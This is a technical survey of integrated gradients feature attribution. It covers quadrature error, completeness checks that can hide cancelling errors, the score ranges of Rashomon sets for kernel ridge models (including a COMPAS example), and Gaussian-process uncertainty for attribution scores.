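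The same reasoning applies to the polynomial kernel with power p. Its slopes along the line are polynomials in t of degree at most p - 1, so p/2 Gauss–Legendre points, rounded up, give the exact entries of Φ. For analytic functions that aren't polynomials, such as the Gaussian kernel, the error of Gauss–Legendre typically falls by a roughly constant factor with each extra point. But if the path is much longer than the width σ, the kernel varies only in a short stretch near the reference point, and a rule whose points are more than σ apart can miss most of that variation.

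Most of these differences disappear when the model has a kink, a point where its slope jumps, because the rules integrate the slope. The trapezoid and midpoint rules then go wrong only in the step that contains the jump, but both have an error there of the order of the jump's size divided by n. In the loan model, the trapezoid rule's score for age is off by 0.28 with 10 steps and by 0.028 with 100, so the error falls to a tenth. With a smooth integrand, it would have fallen to a hundredth. Gauss–Legendre does slightly worse than the trapezoid rule here.

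If the positions of the kinks are known, one can cut the path there and apply the rule to each piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur's exact method does this with one midpoint per piece. For a spline, the cuts would be at the knots. A cubic spline's slope is quadratic between knots, so two Gauss–Legendre points per piece are enough to integrate it exactly.

### Integrate once, then multiply

Φ doesn't depend on the coefficients, so we compute it only once for each pair of input and baseline. Suppose a kernel ridge model has seven features and 1,000 reference points, and we use 1,000 quadrature steps. Filling in Φ takes about seven million slope values, and each new coefficient vector then takes 7,000 multiplications. For a single fitted model, Φ saves no work, because integrating the whole model's slopes directly takes about as much computation. Φ is useful when we want scores for thousands of coefficient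 vectors, or want to know how high or low a score can go as the coefficients vary.

The approximation doesn't disturb the linearity. A quadrature rule with points t_1, ..., t_n and weights c_1, ..., c_n replaces the integral for feature i with

(x_i - z_i) · [c_1·∂_i h(γ(t_1)) + ... + c_n·∂_i h(γ(t_n))].

Like the integral, this sum is linear, so its value for a weighted sum of basis functions is the same weighted sum of its values for each function. The approximate scores are therefore Φ̂α, where Φ̂ is the matrix of approximate entries, and they are exactly linear in α apart from rounding. Captum's source code implements this formula directly. It multiplies the gradients by fixed step sizes, adds the products and multiplies the total by the distance from the baseline.

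The error in the scores, (Φ̂ - Φ)α, is also linear in the coefficients, so large coefficients magnify small errors in the matrix. If two entries in the same row are off by 0.001 and -0.001, and their coefficients are 500 and -500, the score is off by 1. This can happen in kernel ridge regression with a very small λ, where large coefficients of opposite sign can nearly cancel in the prediction.

### Errors that cancel in the gap

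In most applications no exact scores are available to compare with, but completeness provides a cheap check. The exact scores sum to the gap, so the difference between the sum of the approximate scores and the gap must come from the quadrature. *Partial Order in Chaos* calls its absolute value the gap error,

|φ̂_1 + ... + φ̂_d - (h(x) - h(z))|,

and uses it as a proxy for the accuracy of the scores. Captum can return the same difference, under the name "convergence delta". Computing it takes only two evaluations of the model beyond those for the scores themselves.

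A large gap error proves that at least one score is wrong. A small one proves much less, because errors in different features can cancel. Take

f = (x1 - x2)·(x1 + x2)²

with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). On the path, x1 and x2 both equal t, so the slopes are 4t² and -4t². The exact scores are 4/3 and -4/3, and the gap is zero. A trapezoid rule with a single step averages the slopes at the two ends and returns 2 and -2. Both scores are 50% too large, and the gap error is zero. A one-step right sum returns 4 and -4, also with a gap error of zero. The slopes cancel at every point of the path, so no choice of points or weights could produce a non-zero gap error for this function.

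The Gaussian kernel has a less contrived version of the same problem. In its closed form, the term with J moves credit between features and sums to zero across them. This holds at every point of the path, before integration, so a quadrature error in J does not affect the gap error. If a reference point is equally far from the baseline and the input, any rule symmetric about the midpoint has a gap error of zero for that reference point's column, however few steps it uses.

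Sometimes the check also shows how accurate the individual scores are. In x1·x2², both integrands are multiples of t², so any rule makes the same percentage error in both scores and in their sum. If the gap is off by 0.5%, so is each score. More generally, if all the errors have the same sign, none of them can be larger in absolute size than the gap error.

Measurements on real networks suggest that this weakness matters. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested three networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using every image in the test set and a black baseline. They followed the recommended practice, using the left Riemann sum with enough steps for each image's scores to add up to approximately the gap. The mean relative error, measured against the exact scores, was 25 to 45%. Some of this error may be due to how loosely the sum had to match the gap, rather than to cancellation. Either way, users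 who followed the recommendation would have believed their scores were much more accurate than they were.

In their tests, the trapezoid rule did significantly better with fewer gradient evaluations. A plausible reason is that a network with many small kinks looks smooth at the scale of a single step, even though kinks should reduce both rules to the same order of accuracy.

A stricter check is to double the number of steps and see whether each score changes. For the function above, the trapezoid rule gives the first feature a score of 2 with one step, 1.5 with two and 1.375 with four, so the check reveals the error even though the gap error is zero each time. If the model is linear in its coefficients, one can also check each column of Φ̂ separately, since column j should add up to b_j(x) - b_j(z). Errors can then go unnoticed only if they cancel within a column.

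### How many steps people use

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues approximated the integral with a right Riemann sum and found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%. They advised developers to compare the sum of the scores with the gap between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, and to add steps if the two differed. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps, which they attributed to its being highly nonlinear. Each step requires the gradient at one point, and therefore one forward and one backward pass through the network.

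*Partial Order in Chaos* used the trapezoid rule for kernel ridge models of criminal-risk scores. Ten times as many steps reduced the gap error by a factor of 100, as theory predicts for a smooth integrand, and the analysis cautiously used 1,000 steps. Quadrature was not strictly necessary, because the kernels were Gaussian and polynomial of degree 3, and the integrals for both have closed forms. For the polynomial kernel, two Gauss–Legendre points would have been exact. Errors that the gap error does not detect are unlikely to have mattered at 1,000 steps, because they shrink at the same rate as those it does detect once the steps are short compared with the kernel's width.

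Captum now defaults to Gauss–Legendre with 50 points. That is usually more than enough for a smooth model without very steep stretches, but for a ReLU network it may be no more accurate than 50 equal steps. The routine returns the convergence delta only if the user asks for it.

The most detailed recent measurements come from *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026). It applies integrated gradients to a social network, with the users as features, to find out which of them drive a measure of how much attention a topic receives. The measure is log(1 + H), where H is the product of the users' average reach, average activity and average number of replies received, each on a logarithmic scale. Its path integral has a closed form, so the errors of the midpoint rule can be measured directly. For 10,000 users of the network Bluesky, they were as follows:

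| Points | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 30 | 0.011% |
| 100 | 0.001% |
| 300 | 0.00011% |

The error shrinks almost exactly as 1/n². The paper uses 30 points by default where no closed form is available, because the error is then much smaller than the variation between samples of users.

This is an easy case, however. With a baseline of zero, every slope along the path is a constant times t²/(1 + H·t³), so all 10,000 scores depend on a single smooth integral and share the same percentage error. In the paper's synthetic tests, 30 midpoints reproduced the scores of a quadratic function to within rounding error, because its slopes are linear in t and the midpoint rule integrates linear functions exactly. For a smooth nonlinear function built from softplus, the average error per score was about 0.000004. These tests provide little evidence about accuracy on a deep network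 with kinks.

The steps can also vary in length. Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, noticed that most of the change in an image classifier's output often occurs over a short part of the path. In one example, the probability of the predicted class had reached 0.83 a quarter of the way from the baseline to the image and was only 0.89 at the end. With equal steps, most of the gradient evaluations fall where the probability barely changes.

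Their method cuts the path into a few equal intervals and measures how much the probability changes across each. It then divides each interval into equal steps, with the number of steps proportional to the square root of that change. They first tried making the number proportional to the change itself, but this left almost no steps in intervals where the probability changes little. The problem returned when they used more than eight intervals.

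With the Inception network on ImageNet photographs, the method reached a gap error of 0.02 with 2.7 times fewer steps than equal spacing, and a gap error of 0.005 with 3.6 times fewer. Running times fell by factors of 2.6 and 3.6, and measuring the probabilities took at most 3.2% of the total time. The comparison did not include Gauss–Legendre, and it measured accuracy only by the gap error.

For models that are linear in their coefficients, such a scheme also makes the approximate scores no longer exactly linear in the coefficients. The step positions depend on the model's output, so the quadrature rule changes with the coefficients. Choosing the positions from one fitted model and using them for all the others restores linearity.

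## How far can the scores vary among models that fit equally well?

Many coefficient vectors usually fit a data set almost as well as the best one, and each gives its own scores for the same input. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given class whose training loss is at most a chosen tolerance. It is named after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò et al., 2026) credits the statistician Leo Breiman with bringing the term into machine learning in 2001.

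For most kinds of model, one can only explore this set by training many models and comparing them. But if the models are linear in their coefficients and fitted by least squares, both the set and the range of each score have exact formulas.

### With squared loss, the set is an ellipsoid

Write α* for the best-fitting coefficients and ε for the extra loss that we allow above the minimum. The squared loss is a quadratic function of α, with or without a ridge penalty, and its slope at the minimum is zero. The loss at any other α is therefore the minimum plus a purely quadratic term:

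L(α) = L(α*) + (α - α*)ᵀA(α - α*),

where A is a matrix that doesn't depend on α. The Rashomon set contains the coefficient vectors for which the last term is at most ε:

(α - α*)ᵀA(α - α*) ≤ ε.

With two coefficients this is a filled ellipse centred on α*, and with more it is an ellipsoid. To find A for kernel ridge regression, collect the quadratic terms of the loss. The squared error (1/R)·‖y - Kα‖² contributes K²/R, and the penalty λ·αᵀKα contributes λK, so

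A = K²/R + λK = (K/R + λI)K.

In the earlier example with two reference points, the best coefficients are (-2, 6), and the minimum loss is 12. If we raise both coefficients by 1, the loss rises to 15. If we raise the first by 1 and lower the second by 1, the loss rises only to 12.5, because the two changes partly cancel in the predictions. The ellipse is therefore longer in the second direction. If we allow a loss 2% above the minimum (ε = 0.24), the ellipse extends 0.98 from its centre in that direction and 0.4 in the other.

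(If two reference points coincide, A has no inverse, because one can raise one coefficient and lower the other without changing the model at all. The scores don't change either, so it is enough to merge the two points.)

### The exact range of a score

Every integrated gradients score of such a model has the form a·α, where a is a row of the attribution matrix Φ. The score therefore ranges from the smallest to the largest value of a·α over the ellipsoid.

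A change of variables turns the ellipsoid into a ball. Let A^(1/2) be the symmetric matrix whose square is A, and let u = A^(1/2)(α - α*). The condition on α then says only that the length of u is at most √ε. The score becomes

a·α = a·α* + (A^(-1/2)a)·u.

The last term is largest when u points in the same direction as A^(-1/2)a and has the full length √ε, and it is smallest when u points the opposite way. The score therefore ranges over exactly

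a·α* ± √ε · ‖A^(-1/2)a‖.

The length in this formula equals √(aᵀA⁻¹a), which is easier to compute. Each end of the range is the score of some model in the set, and so is every value in between.

For the small model, suppose A is the identity matrix. This holds if there is no penalty and, in the training data, the square of each basis function averages 1 and the product of any two different basis functions averages 0. Let ε = 0.04, so √ε = 0.2. The half-width of each range is then 0.2 times the length of a.

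| Quantity | a | Length of a | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of feature 1 | (2, 0, 6) | 6.32 | 5 ± 1.26 |
| Score of feature 2 | (0, 3, 12) | 12.37 | 3 ± 2.47 |
| Feature 1 minus feature 2 | (2, -3, -6) | 7 | 2 ± 1.4 |
| Gap | (2, 3, 18) | 18.36 | 8 ± 3.67 |

Feature 1 has a higher score than feature 2 in every model in the set, even though the first two ranges overlap between 3.74 and 5.47. The difference of the two scores is also a weighted sum of the coefficients, with the difference of the two rows as its weights, and it is at least 0.6 for every model in the set.

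The ranges overlap because they combine scores from different models. Both scores rise with w3, so they tend to move together. The model that gives feature 2 its highest score, 5.47, gives feature 1 a score of 6.16. The two scores are closest in the model with w = (0.943, -0.914, 0.671), where they are 5.91 and 5.31.

The last row of the table shows that the gap also varies. Models with nearly the same average loss can make different predictions for a particular input, and here the gap can be anything from 4.33 to 11.67.

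### Comparisons on which every model agrees

*Partial Order in Chaos* builds its explanations from statements that hold for every model in the set. It first checks whether a feature's score has the same sign in all of them. For two features that pass this test, the difference of their absolute scores is linear in the coefficients, so the range formula can be used to check whether the difference also keeps one sign. If it does, one feature is more important than the other for this input; otherwise, the two are incomparable.

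The result is a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs of features may have no order. One can draw it as a diagram with arrows from less important to more important features. A partial order must be transitive, which means that if feature 1 is above feature 2 and feature 2 is above feature 3, then feature 1 is above feature 3. Full agreement among the models guarantees this, because if every model puts 1 above 2 and 2 above 3, then every model also puts 1 above 3.

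Majority voting among the models doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking. Suppose three models rank three features, from most to least important, as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two models put 1 above 2, two put 2 above 3, and two put 3 above 1, so the majority's comparisons form a cycle. Requiring a larger majority doesn't remove the problem. If ten models rank ten features in the ten rotations of one order, the comparisons still form a cycle, and nine of the ten models support each comparison in it.

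Once the model is fitted, the calculation takes little computation. The largest step is factorising the R-by-R matrix A, which is needed only once. Checking the sign of a score or comparing two scores then takes one use of the range formula, so seven features require seven sign checks and at most 21 comparisons.

### Two defendants and their COMPAS scores

In one experiment, *Partial Order in Chaos* trained kernel ridge models to predict the scores given by COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. The public data on these scores, which the news organisation ProPublica obtained from a county in Florida, also include each defendant's age, sex, race, past offences and current charge, and the models predicted the score from facts of this kind. The test error was 2.11 points with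 the Gaussian kernel and 2.12 with the cubic polynomial kernel.

They then compared two defendants with predicted scores of 4.9 and 2.5. They used the second as the baseline, so the attributions divide the 2.4-point gap between the two scores. They counted models as fitting equally well if their loss was no more than 2% above the minimum.

The score for age was positive and the largest in every model of the set. The score for race changed sign between models, so some attribute a higher predicted risk to the difference in race and others a lower one. A user who had fitted only one of these models would have reported the sign of its race score as a finding. Race is also a category, so the straight path passes through values that no defendant has, which raises a separate question about what the race score means.

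The statement about age is robust within the set, but the predictions it explains are not very accurate. Their typical error is about 2.1 points, nearly as large as the 2.4-point difference between the two defendants.

### A larger tolerance removes statements but never reverses them

The data do not determine the right tolerance, and the statements depend on the choice of 2%. A larger ε gives a larger ellipsoid around the same centre, so models that agree on a statement may stop agreeing as ε grows, but they cannot all come to agree on the opposite. The width of each range is proportional to the square root of ε, so quadrupling the tolerance doubles the width.

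One can therefore report the tolerance at which each statement fails instead of picking one value in advance. For a weighted sum a·α, that tolerance is

(a·α*)² / (aᵀA⁻¹a).

In the small model, feature 2's score is positive in every model until ε reaches 9/153, or about 0.059. Feature 1 ranks above feature 2 until ε reaches 4/49, or about 0.082, which is roughly twice the tolerance used above. Feature 1's score remains positive up to 0.625. Readers can compare these thresholds to see which conclusions are fragile without first agreeing on a tolerance.

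Sampling noise is one reason to allow some extra loss, because the model that would predict best on new data may not have the lowest loss on the training data. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) uses Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often an average is far from its expected value, to put an upper limit on the chance that a good model falls outside the estimated set. Suppose the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, and a model's expected loss is at least m below the threshold. The chance that its average loss on n training examples exceeds the threshold is then at most 1/(4nm²), which is 1% when n = 10,000 and m = 0.05.

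The bound applies to a model chosen independently of the training data, such as the best one for the whole population. To cover many models at once, the paper adds up their individual bounds. This sum is useless for an ellipsoid, which contains infinitely many models.

### One dissenting model is enough to block a statement

Full agreement is a strict requirement. Two features become incomparable if a single model at the edge of the ellipsoid ranks them the other way, even if nearly all the other models agree.

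Requiring a statement to hold for every model in the set is stricter than it looks when there are many coefficients. If one draws models with R coefficients uniformly from an ellipsoid, the standard deviation of any score is the half-width of its range divided by √(R + 2). With three coefficients, the end of the range is about 2.2 standard deviations from the centre. With 1,000, it is almost 32, so a random draw would practically never come near it. In kernel ridge regression, a statement may therefore fail because of a model that is extremely unusual in the set.

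*Partial Order in Chaos* treats incomparability as a legitimate result because it aims to report only what the good models agree on. It also proves that every relation in its partial orders holds in the rankings that existing approaches produce. For example, one common approach averages the scores over models, and if feature 1 has the larger score in every model, it also has the larger average. Someone who prefers a complete ranking can therefore use the partial order to see which parts of that ranking depend on the averaging.

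This addresses the worry that unanimous conclusions may be wrong, but it doesn't help when the models are unanimous about very little. One alternative is to put a probability distribution on the coefficients, so that unusual models count for less. Another is to report the degree of agreement. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026), which compares software packages that build models automatically, does this with a measure called XHack. To calculate it, take the feature that appears most often among the k most important ones in the near-optimal models, and subtract the fraction of models in which it appears there from 1. A value of 0.6 means that no feature is in the top k in more than 40% of the models. In the small model with k = 1, feature 1 comes first in every model, so the value is zero. XHack therefore reflects partial agreement about which features matter, but it condenses the whole set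 of models into one number and doesn't show how far they agree on individual comparisons.

### The set covers one class, and COMPAS may not belong to it

The COMPAS experiment explains models that imitate COMPAS. The program's formula is secret, and it may use information that the public data don't contain. If the program is not a kernel ridge model of the recorded features, it lies outside the ellipsoid, and conclusions shared by every model inside the ellipsoid may not hold for it. The changing sign of the race score shows that this data set and this class of models don't determine the score's direction. It is no evidence about whether COMPAS itself uses race. The formal claim of *Partial Order in Chaos* likewise covers only the models in the chosen class that fit the data well.

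The limit matters even when the goal is not to explain COMPAS. The Gaussian and cubic kernels have nearly equal test errors, so a modeller could have picked either. But each kernel has its own ellipsoid, and agreement among the models in one doesn't imply agreement among those in the other. The set for a Gaussian kernel with one width also excludes Gaussian models with other widths.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tested how much a model's class affects its feature scores on 24 data sets. The study used SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, to compare pairs of classifiers that predicted the same label. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the correlation between the two models' feature rankings was below 0.5. Models of the same class mostly agreed, but tree-based models agreed much less with linear ones. In one example, a tree-based model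 and a logistic regression both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the tree-based model gives most weight to prior convictions and the logistic regression to age.

Part of the explanation is interactions, which a linear model can't represent. Thackshanaramana presents a theorem that the difference in agreement persists however much data there is, as long as the true function contains an interaction. The paper also states that, for classes that can represent different functions, the difference vanishes only when the true function is additive. But additivity doesn't seem to be enough, because curvature can reorder the scores too. For example, suppose the true function is x1³ + x2, with both features spread evenly and independently between -1 and 1. At the input (0.5, 0.2), with a baseline of zero, the scores are 0.125 and 0.2. The best linear approximation is 0.6·x1 + x2, which gives 0.3 and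 0.2. Both models predict a positive output, but x2 has the higher score under the true function and x1 has the higher score under the linear approximation.

The strong agreement within a class is compatible with the COMPAS result, where models with the same kernel disagreed even about a sign, because the two studies look at different models. Thackshanaramana compared models that a training procedure returned. Pairs from the same class trained on the same data had a correlation of 1.000 with no spread, which suggests that they were almost the same model. The ellipsoid also contains models that no training run would return, as long as their loss is low enough.

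A cautious user can repeat the calculation for several model classes and keep only the statements that hold in all of them. This is easy for several kernels. It doesn't extend directly to tree ensembles, because they lack the ellipsoid and ordinary integrated gradients doesn't work for them.

### Correlated features make the ranges wide

The range formula implies that the ranges are wide when the coefficients can move in a direction that changes the scores a lot but the loss very little. Strongly correlated features create such directions.

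In the extreme case, two features are identical in the training data and the model is w1·x1 + w2·x2. The fit then depends only on w1 + w2. Without a penalty, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (100, -99) fit equally well, and the range of each score is infinite. A ridge penalty of λ·(w1² + w2²) makes the range finite. Among models whose penalized loss is within ε of the minimum, w1 - w2 ranges from -√(2ε/λ) to √(2ε/λ). If λ = 0.01 and the minimum loss is 0.25, mostly from noise, a tolerance of 2% gives ε = 0.005, and w1 - w2 ranges from -1 to 1. At the input (2, 2) with a zero baseline, either feature's score can exceed the other's by up to 2, so the two features are incomparable.

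*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) generalizes this example. Suppose a good model gives feature j a higher score than feature k, and a second model swaps the two inputs before doing the same calculation. If the two features play symmetric roles in the data, the second model has the same loss, but the scores of j and k are reversed. Any class that contains both models therefore has good models that rank the two features differently. The paper notes that neural networks, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and the Lasso (a linear regression with a penalty that sets some coefficients to zero) all allow such swaps.

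Kernel ridge regression with fixed reference points allows the swapped model only if swapping the two features maps the set of reference points onto itself, although a model close to the swapped one may still be in the class. Real features are also seldom exactly symmetric, so the argument needs a tolerance large enough to cover the resulting difference in loss. According to the paper's title, no ranking can be "faithful, stable, and complete" when features are collinear. A partial order gives up completeness by leaving such pairs unranked.

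### Classifiers and the last layer of a neural network

For classifiers, the usual loss is logistic and not quadratic, so the Rashomon set is no longer an exact ellipsoid. Near its minimum, however, a smooth loss is approximately quadratic, and its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian H, takes the place of 2A. *ElliCE* (2026) uses this approximation to give people advice that will not fail if a lender, for example, replaces its model with another good one. The method looks for a changed input x that every model in the approximate set would accept. Writing θ̂ for the best-fitting coefficients, the lowest output that any of these models gives to x is

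θ̂·x - √(2ε·xᵀH⁻¹x).

This is the lower end of the range formula, with the input in place of the row a. If we use a row of the attribution matrix instead, the same expression bounds an integrated gradients score for the logit.

The quadratic approximation to the Rashomon set can include models that exceed the tolerance and leave out others that satisfy it. Consider a logistic regression with only an intercept, fitted to data in which 80% of the examples are positive. The best intercept is ln 4, about 1.39. For ε = 0.05, the approximate set runs from 0.60 to 2.18, but the true set runs from 0.65 to 2.25. For a classifier, a comparison that holds by a small margin should therefore be checked against the actual loss.

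*ElliCE* extends its method to neural networks by freezing all layers except the last. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) does the same for networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with learned examples, called prototypes. The last layer of these networks is a logistic regression with several classes, so the approximate set is again an ellipsoid. But a layer that connects 2,000 prototypes to 200 classes has 400,000 weights, so its Hessian has 160 billion entries. The paper describes a way to draw models from the ellipsoid without storing the full matrix. It also considers a smaller set in which each prototype can only support its own class.

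Freezing the earlier layers leaves out all the disagreement that comes from them. To include it, researchers train complete networks several times. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks on five data sets, including spoken letters, handwritten digits and small photographs. Within a pool they varied only the initial weights, only the order of the training data or only the dropout (which randomly switches off units during training). In a further pool they varied all three. They then took pairs of near-optimal networks that predicted the same class for an input, and measured how similar the two networks' attributions were under integrated gradients and three other methods.

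On the tabular data, the networks' most important features generally overlapped least when the initial weights varied. For images, the source of randomness made less difference. Counting the near-optimal networks is a poor substitute for comparing their scores, because pools with more of them didn't necessarily disagree more. Varying the initial weights often produced fewer near-optimal networks than varying the data order or dropout, but their predictions disagreed more.

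Disagreement within a pool of 100 networks proves that good models can disagree, but even if all 100 agree, a good model outside the pool may not. In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, Li, Barnard and Deng search for such models deliberately. They argue that a sampling method should work with any reference model and any loss, and should return a small set of valid models whose attributions differ as much as possible. This makes better use of each model than repeated training does, but the resulting ranges are still only lower bounds on the true ones.

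Some model classes allow a more systematic search. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) studies logistic regressions limited to 10 of 1,000 features. Each choice of features is a separate case, so the good models don't form a single ellipsoid. On synthetic data with strongly correlated features, the method saved the 1,000 best models it found. It then reported how often these models used each feature, and the feature's lowest, highest and average importance across them.

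Models can also behave identically on the data and still have different attributions. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) studied policies, which are rules that choose an action in each situation. Formal verification confirmed that several policies behaved identically in their environment, but their feature attributions differed. When the environment changed, the policies began to act differently. Hidden differences like these can affect integrated gradients because its path usually passes through inputs unlike any in the training data, where two models with the same loss can have very different slopes.

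## What are the error bars on a score when the coefficients are estimated?

Training data contain noise, so the fitted coefficients are uncertain, and so are the scores. Because the scores are a fixed matrix times the coefficients, a short formula carries the uncertainty over. If the coefficients α have mean m and covariance matrix Σ, the scores φ = Φα have

mean Φm and covariance ΦΣΦᵀ.

The scores differ from their mean by Φ(α - m). Their covariance is the average of this vector times its own transpose, which equals ΦΣΦᵀ because Σ is the average of (α - m)(α - m)ᵀ. This formula holds for any distribution of the coefficients with mean m and covariance Σ. If the coefficients are jointly Gaussian, so are the scores, because weighted sums of jointly Gaussian numbers are Gaussian.

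Suppose that in the small model Σ = 0.01·I, so each coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.1 and no two are correlated. Ordinary least squares would give this Σ with 100 training examples, a noise variance of 1 and the same matrix A = I as in the earlier worst-case ranges. The rows of Φ are (2, 0, 6) and (0, 3, 12), so

- the variance of feature 1's score is 0.01·(4 + 36) = 0.40;
- the variance of feature 2's score is 0.01·(9 + 144) = 1.53;
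- their covariance is 0.01·(6 · 12) = 0.72.

The scores are therefore 5 and 3 with standard deviations of 0.63 and 1.24, and their correlation is 0.92. (The worst-case ranges extend exactly two of these standard deviations to each side.)

### Why separate error bars mislead

The errors in the scores 5 ± 0.63 and 3 ± 1.24 are correlated, so the variance of the difference between the scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. This is 0.40 + 1.53 - 1.44 = 0.49, which gives a standard deviation of 0.70. Feature 1's lead of 2 is therefore 2.9 standard deviations, and if the coefficients are Gaussian, the probability that feature 1 has the higher score is 99.8%. A reader who sees only the two scores and their error bars will probably treat the errors as independent. The standard deviation would then be √(0.40 + 1.53) = 1.39, which makes the lead only 1.4 standard deviations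 and the probability 92.5%.

For the gap, the separate error bars understate the uncertainty instead of overstating it. They again give a standard deviation of 1.39, but the correct value is 1.84 because both scores rise with w3.

When features are strongly correlated, the errors in their scores usually have opposite signs. Take the model w1·x1 + w2·x2 at the input (2, 2) with a zero baseline. Suppose each weight has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is -0.99. Each score then has a standard deviation of 2, but the standard deviation of their sum is only 0.28, because the data determine w1 + w2 much more precisely than the split between the two weights. A table of scores should therefore include the whole covariance matrix ΦΣΦᵀ, or at least an error bar for each comparison the reader might want to make.

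Butler and colleagues start from the linear case too. In Bayesian linear regression, the modeller puts a Gaussian prior on the weights, and the data turn it into a Gaussian posterior with covariance

Σ = (Σ_0⁻¹ + XᵀX/s²)⁻¹,

where Σ_0 is the prior covariance, X the table of training inputs and s² the noise variance. Feature i's score then has the variance Σ_ii·(x_i - z_i)². A feature that stays at its baseline value has a score of exactly zero with no uncertainty, and the error bar widens in proportion to the distance the feature moves. The same posterior formula works for any fixed basis functions if X lists their values instead of the raw features.

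### From uncertain coefficients to uncertain functions

For kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel, error bars that reflect only uncertainty about the coefficients are too small far from the data. Every similarity to a reference point is close to zero there, so the model predicts almost exactly zero whatever its coefficients are, and the error bar on the prediction is also close to zero.

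A Gaussian process avoids this by treating the whole function h as random. It is a distribution over functions under which the outputs at any finite list of inputs are jointly Gaussian. It is specified by a mean function μ(x) and a kernel k(x, x') that gives the covariance between the outputs at x and x'. This distribution is the prior, and conditioning it on the training data gives a posterior that is also a Gaussian process. If the prior mean is zero, the posterior mean is the kernel ridge fit. Far from the data, the posterior variance returns to the prior variance.

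The main theorem of Butler and colleagues is that integrated gradients preserves this structure. If μ has continuous first derivatives and k has continuous second derivatives, then the score of feature i, as a function of the input x, is itself a Gaussian process. Its mean is the integrated gradients score of μ, and the covariance between its values at x and x' is

(x_i - z_i)·(x'_i - z_i) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂_i ∂'_i k(z + u·(x - z), z + t·(x' - z)) du dt,

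where ∂_i differentiates in feature i of the kernel's first input and ∂'_i in feature i of its second. In other words, one applies integrated gradients to the kernel twice, once per input.

The proof shows that Gaussian values stay Gaussian through the four operations that produce a score: differentiate h, restrict the derivative to the line, integrate, and multiply by the distance moved. Restricting and multiplying preserve Gaussianity directly. A derivative is a limit of differences between outputs and an integral is a limit of sums, so both are limits of weighted sums of jointly Gaussian values. These weighted sums are Gaussian, and so is their limit if their means and variances converge, which the smoothness conditions guarantee. Gaussian and polynomial kernels satisfy the conditions. The kernel exp(-‖x - x'‖) does not, and functions drawn from it are not differentiable.

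For a model with finitely many Gaussian coefficients, the theorem reduces to ΦΣΦᵀ. The theorem describes one feature at a time, but comparing two features also requires the covariance between their scores. This covariance follows from the same proof, with ∂'_j and x'_j - z_j in place of ∂'_i and x'_i - z_i.

### Formulas for the Gaussian kernel

For a Gaussian process with zero prior mean, fitted to training outputs y, the score of feature i has

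mean Φ_i(K + s²I)⁻¹y and variance B_i - Φ_i(K + s²I)⁻¹Φ_iᵀ.

Φ_i is row i of the attribution matrix, with the training inputs as reference points. B_i is the score's variance before any data are observed, and the term after it is the reduction in variance from the data. The outputs y appear only in the mean, so for fixed kernel settings the error bar depends on the training inputs but not on the observed outputs.

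For the Gaussian kernel, the entries of Φ_i have the closed form given earlier, so only B_i is new. The expression that Butler and colleagues derive for it is shorter if one measures every feature in units of its width. Let V be the prior variance of the model's output at any one input, L the length of the path in these units, and p_i = (x_i - z_i)²/L² feature i's share of the squared length. Their formula then becomes

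B_i = V·p_i·[(1 - p_i)·√(2π)·L·erf(L/√2) + 2(2p_i - 1)·(1 - exp(-L²/2))].

With a single feature, p_i = 1 and B_i = 2V·(1 - exp(-L²/2)), which is the variance of the gap, as completeness requires. (Anyone who checks the derivation should know that one line in their appendix has a plus sign where the final formula correctly has a minus.)

For example, suppose V = 1, the width is 2 for both features, the input is (2, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Before any data, both scores have mean zero, with standard deviations of 0.84 and 1.15. Suppose we then observe an output of 1 at the point (2, 0), with a noise variance of 0.25. The entries of Φ for this reference point are 0.325 and -0.607, as computed earlier. The coefficient is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so the mean scores are 0.26 and -0.49, and the standard deviations fall to 0.79 and 1.01. The error bars are still much wider than the scores because one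 observation gives little information about a path of this length.

The gap's prior variance cannot exceed 2V, but B_i keeps growing with the path length L whenever more than one feature moves. With two features that move equally far and L = 10, each score has a standard deviation of 2.5·√V, while the gap's is 1.4·√V. The two scores have a correlation of -0.84, so their errors largely cancel in the sum. If the path crosses a region without data, the gap can be fairly certain while the way it is divided among the features is very uncertain.

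### Experiments with Gaussian processes

Butler and colleagues first simulated 500 examples with two features, each spread evenly between 0 and 10. The output was sin(x1)·sin(2·x2) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. They took (0, 0) as the baseline and moved the input along the diagonal to (10, 10). The variance of each feature's score started at zero and grew with the distance from the baseline.

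In this simulation the noise-free function is known, so its exact scores are also known. At (10, 10) they are 1.06 and -1.56. One could test whether the error bars have the right width by repeating the simulation many times and counting how often they contain these values, but Butler and colleagues report no such count.

They then fitted a Gaussian process to predict how long breast cancer patients would stay free of disease, using 30 measurements of cell images as features. The baseline was the average patient. Only a few features had substantial scores for each patient, because fitting a separate width for each feature can switch a feature off by making its width very large. Across 50 patients, the scores furthest from zero also had the widest error bars, so a large score is not necessarily well determined. The plotted bars cover one standard deviation each way, which is only about 68%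 of a Gaussian distribution.

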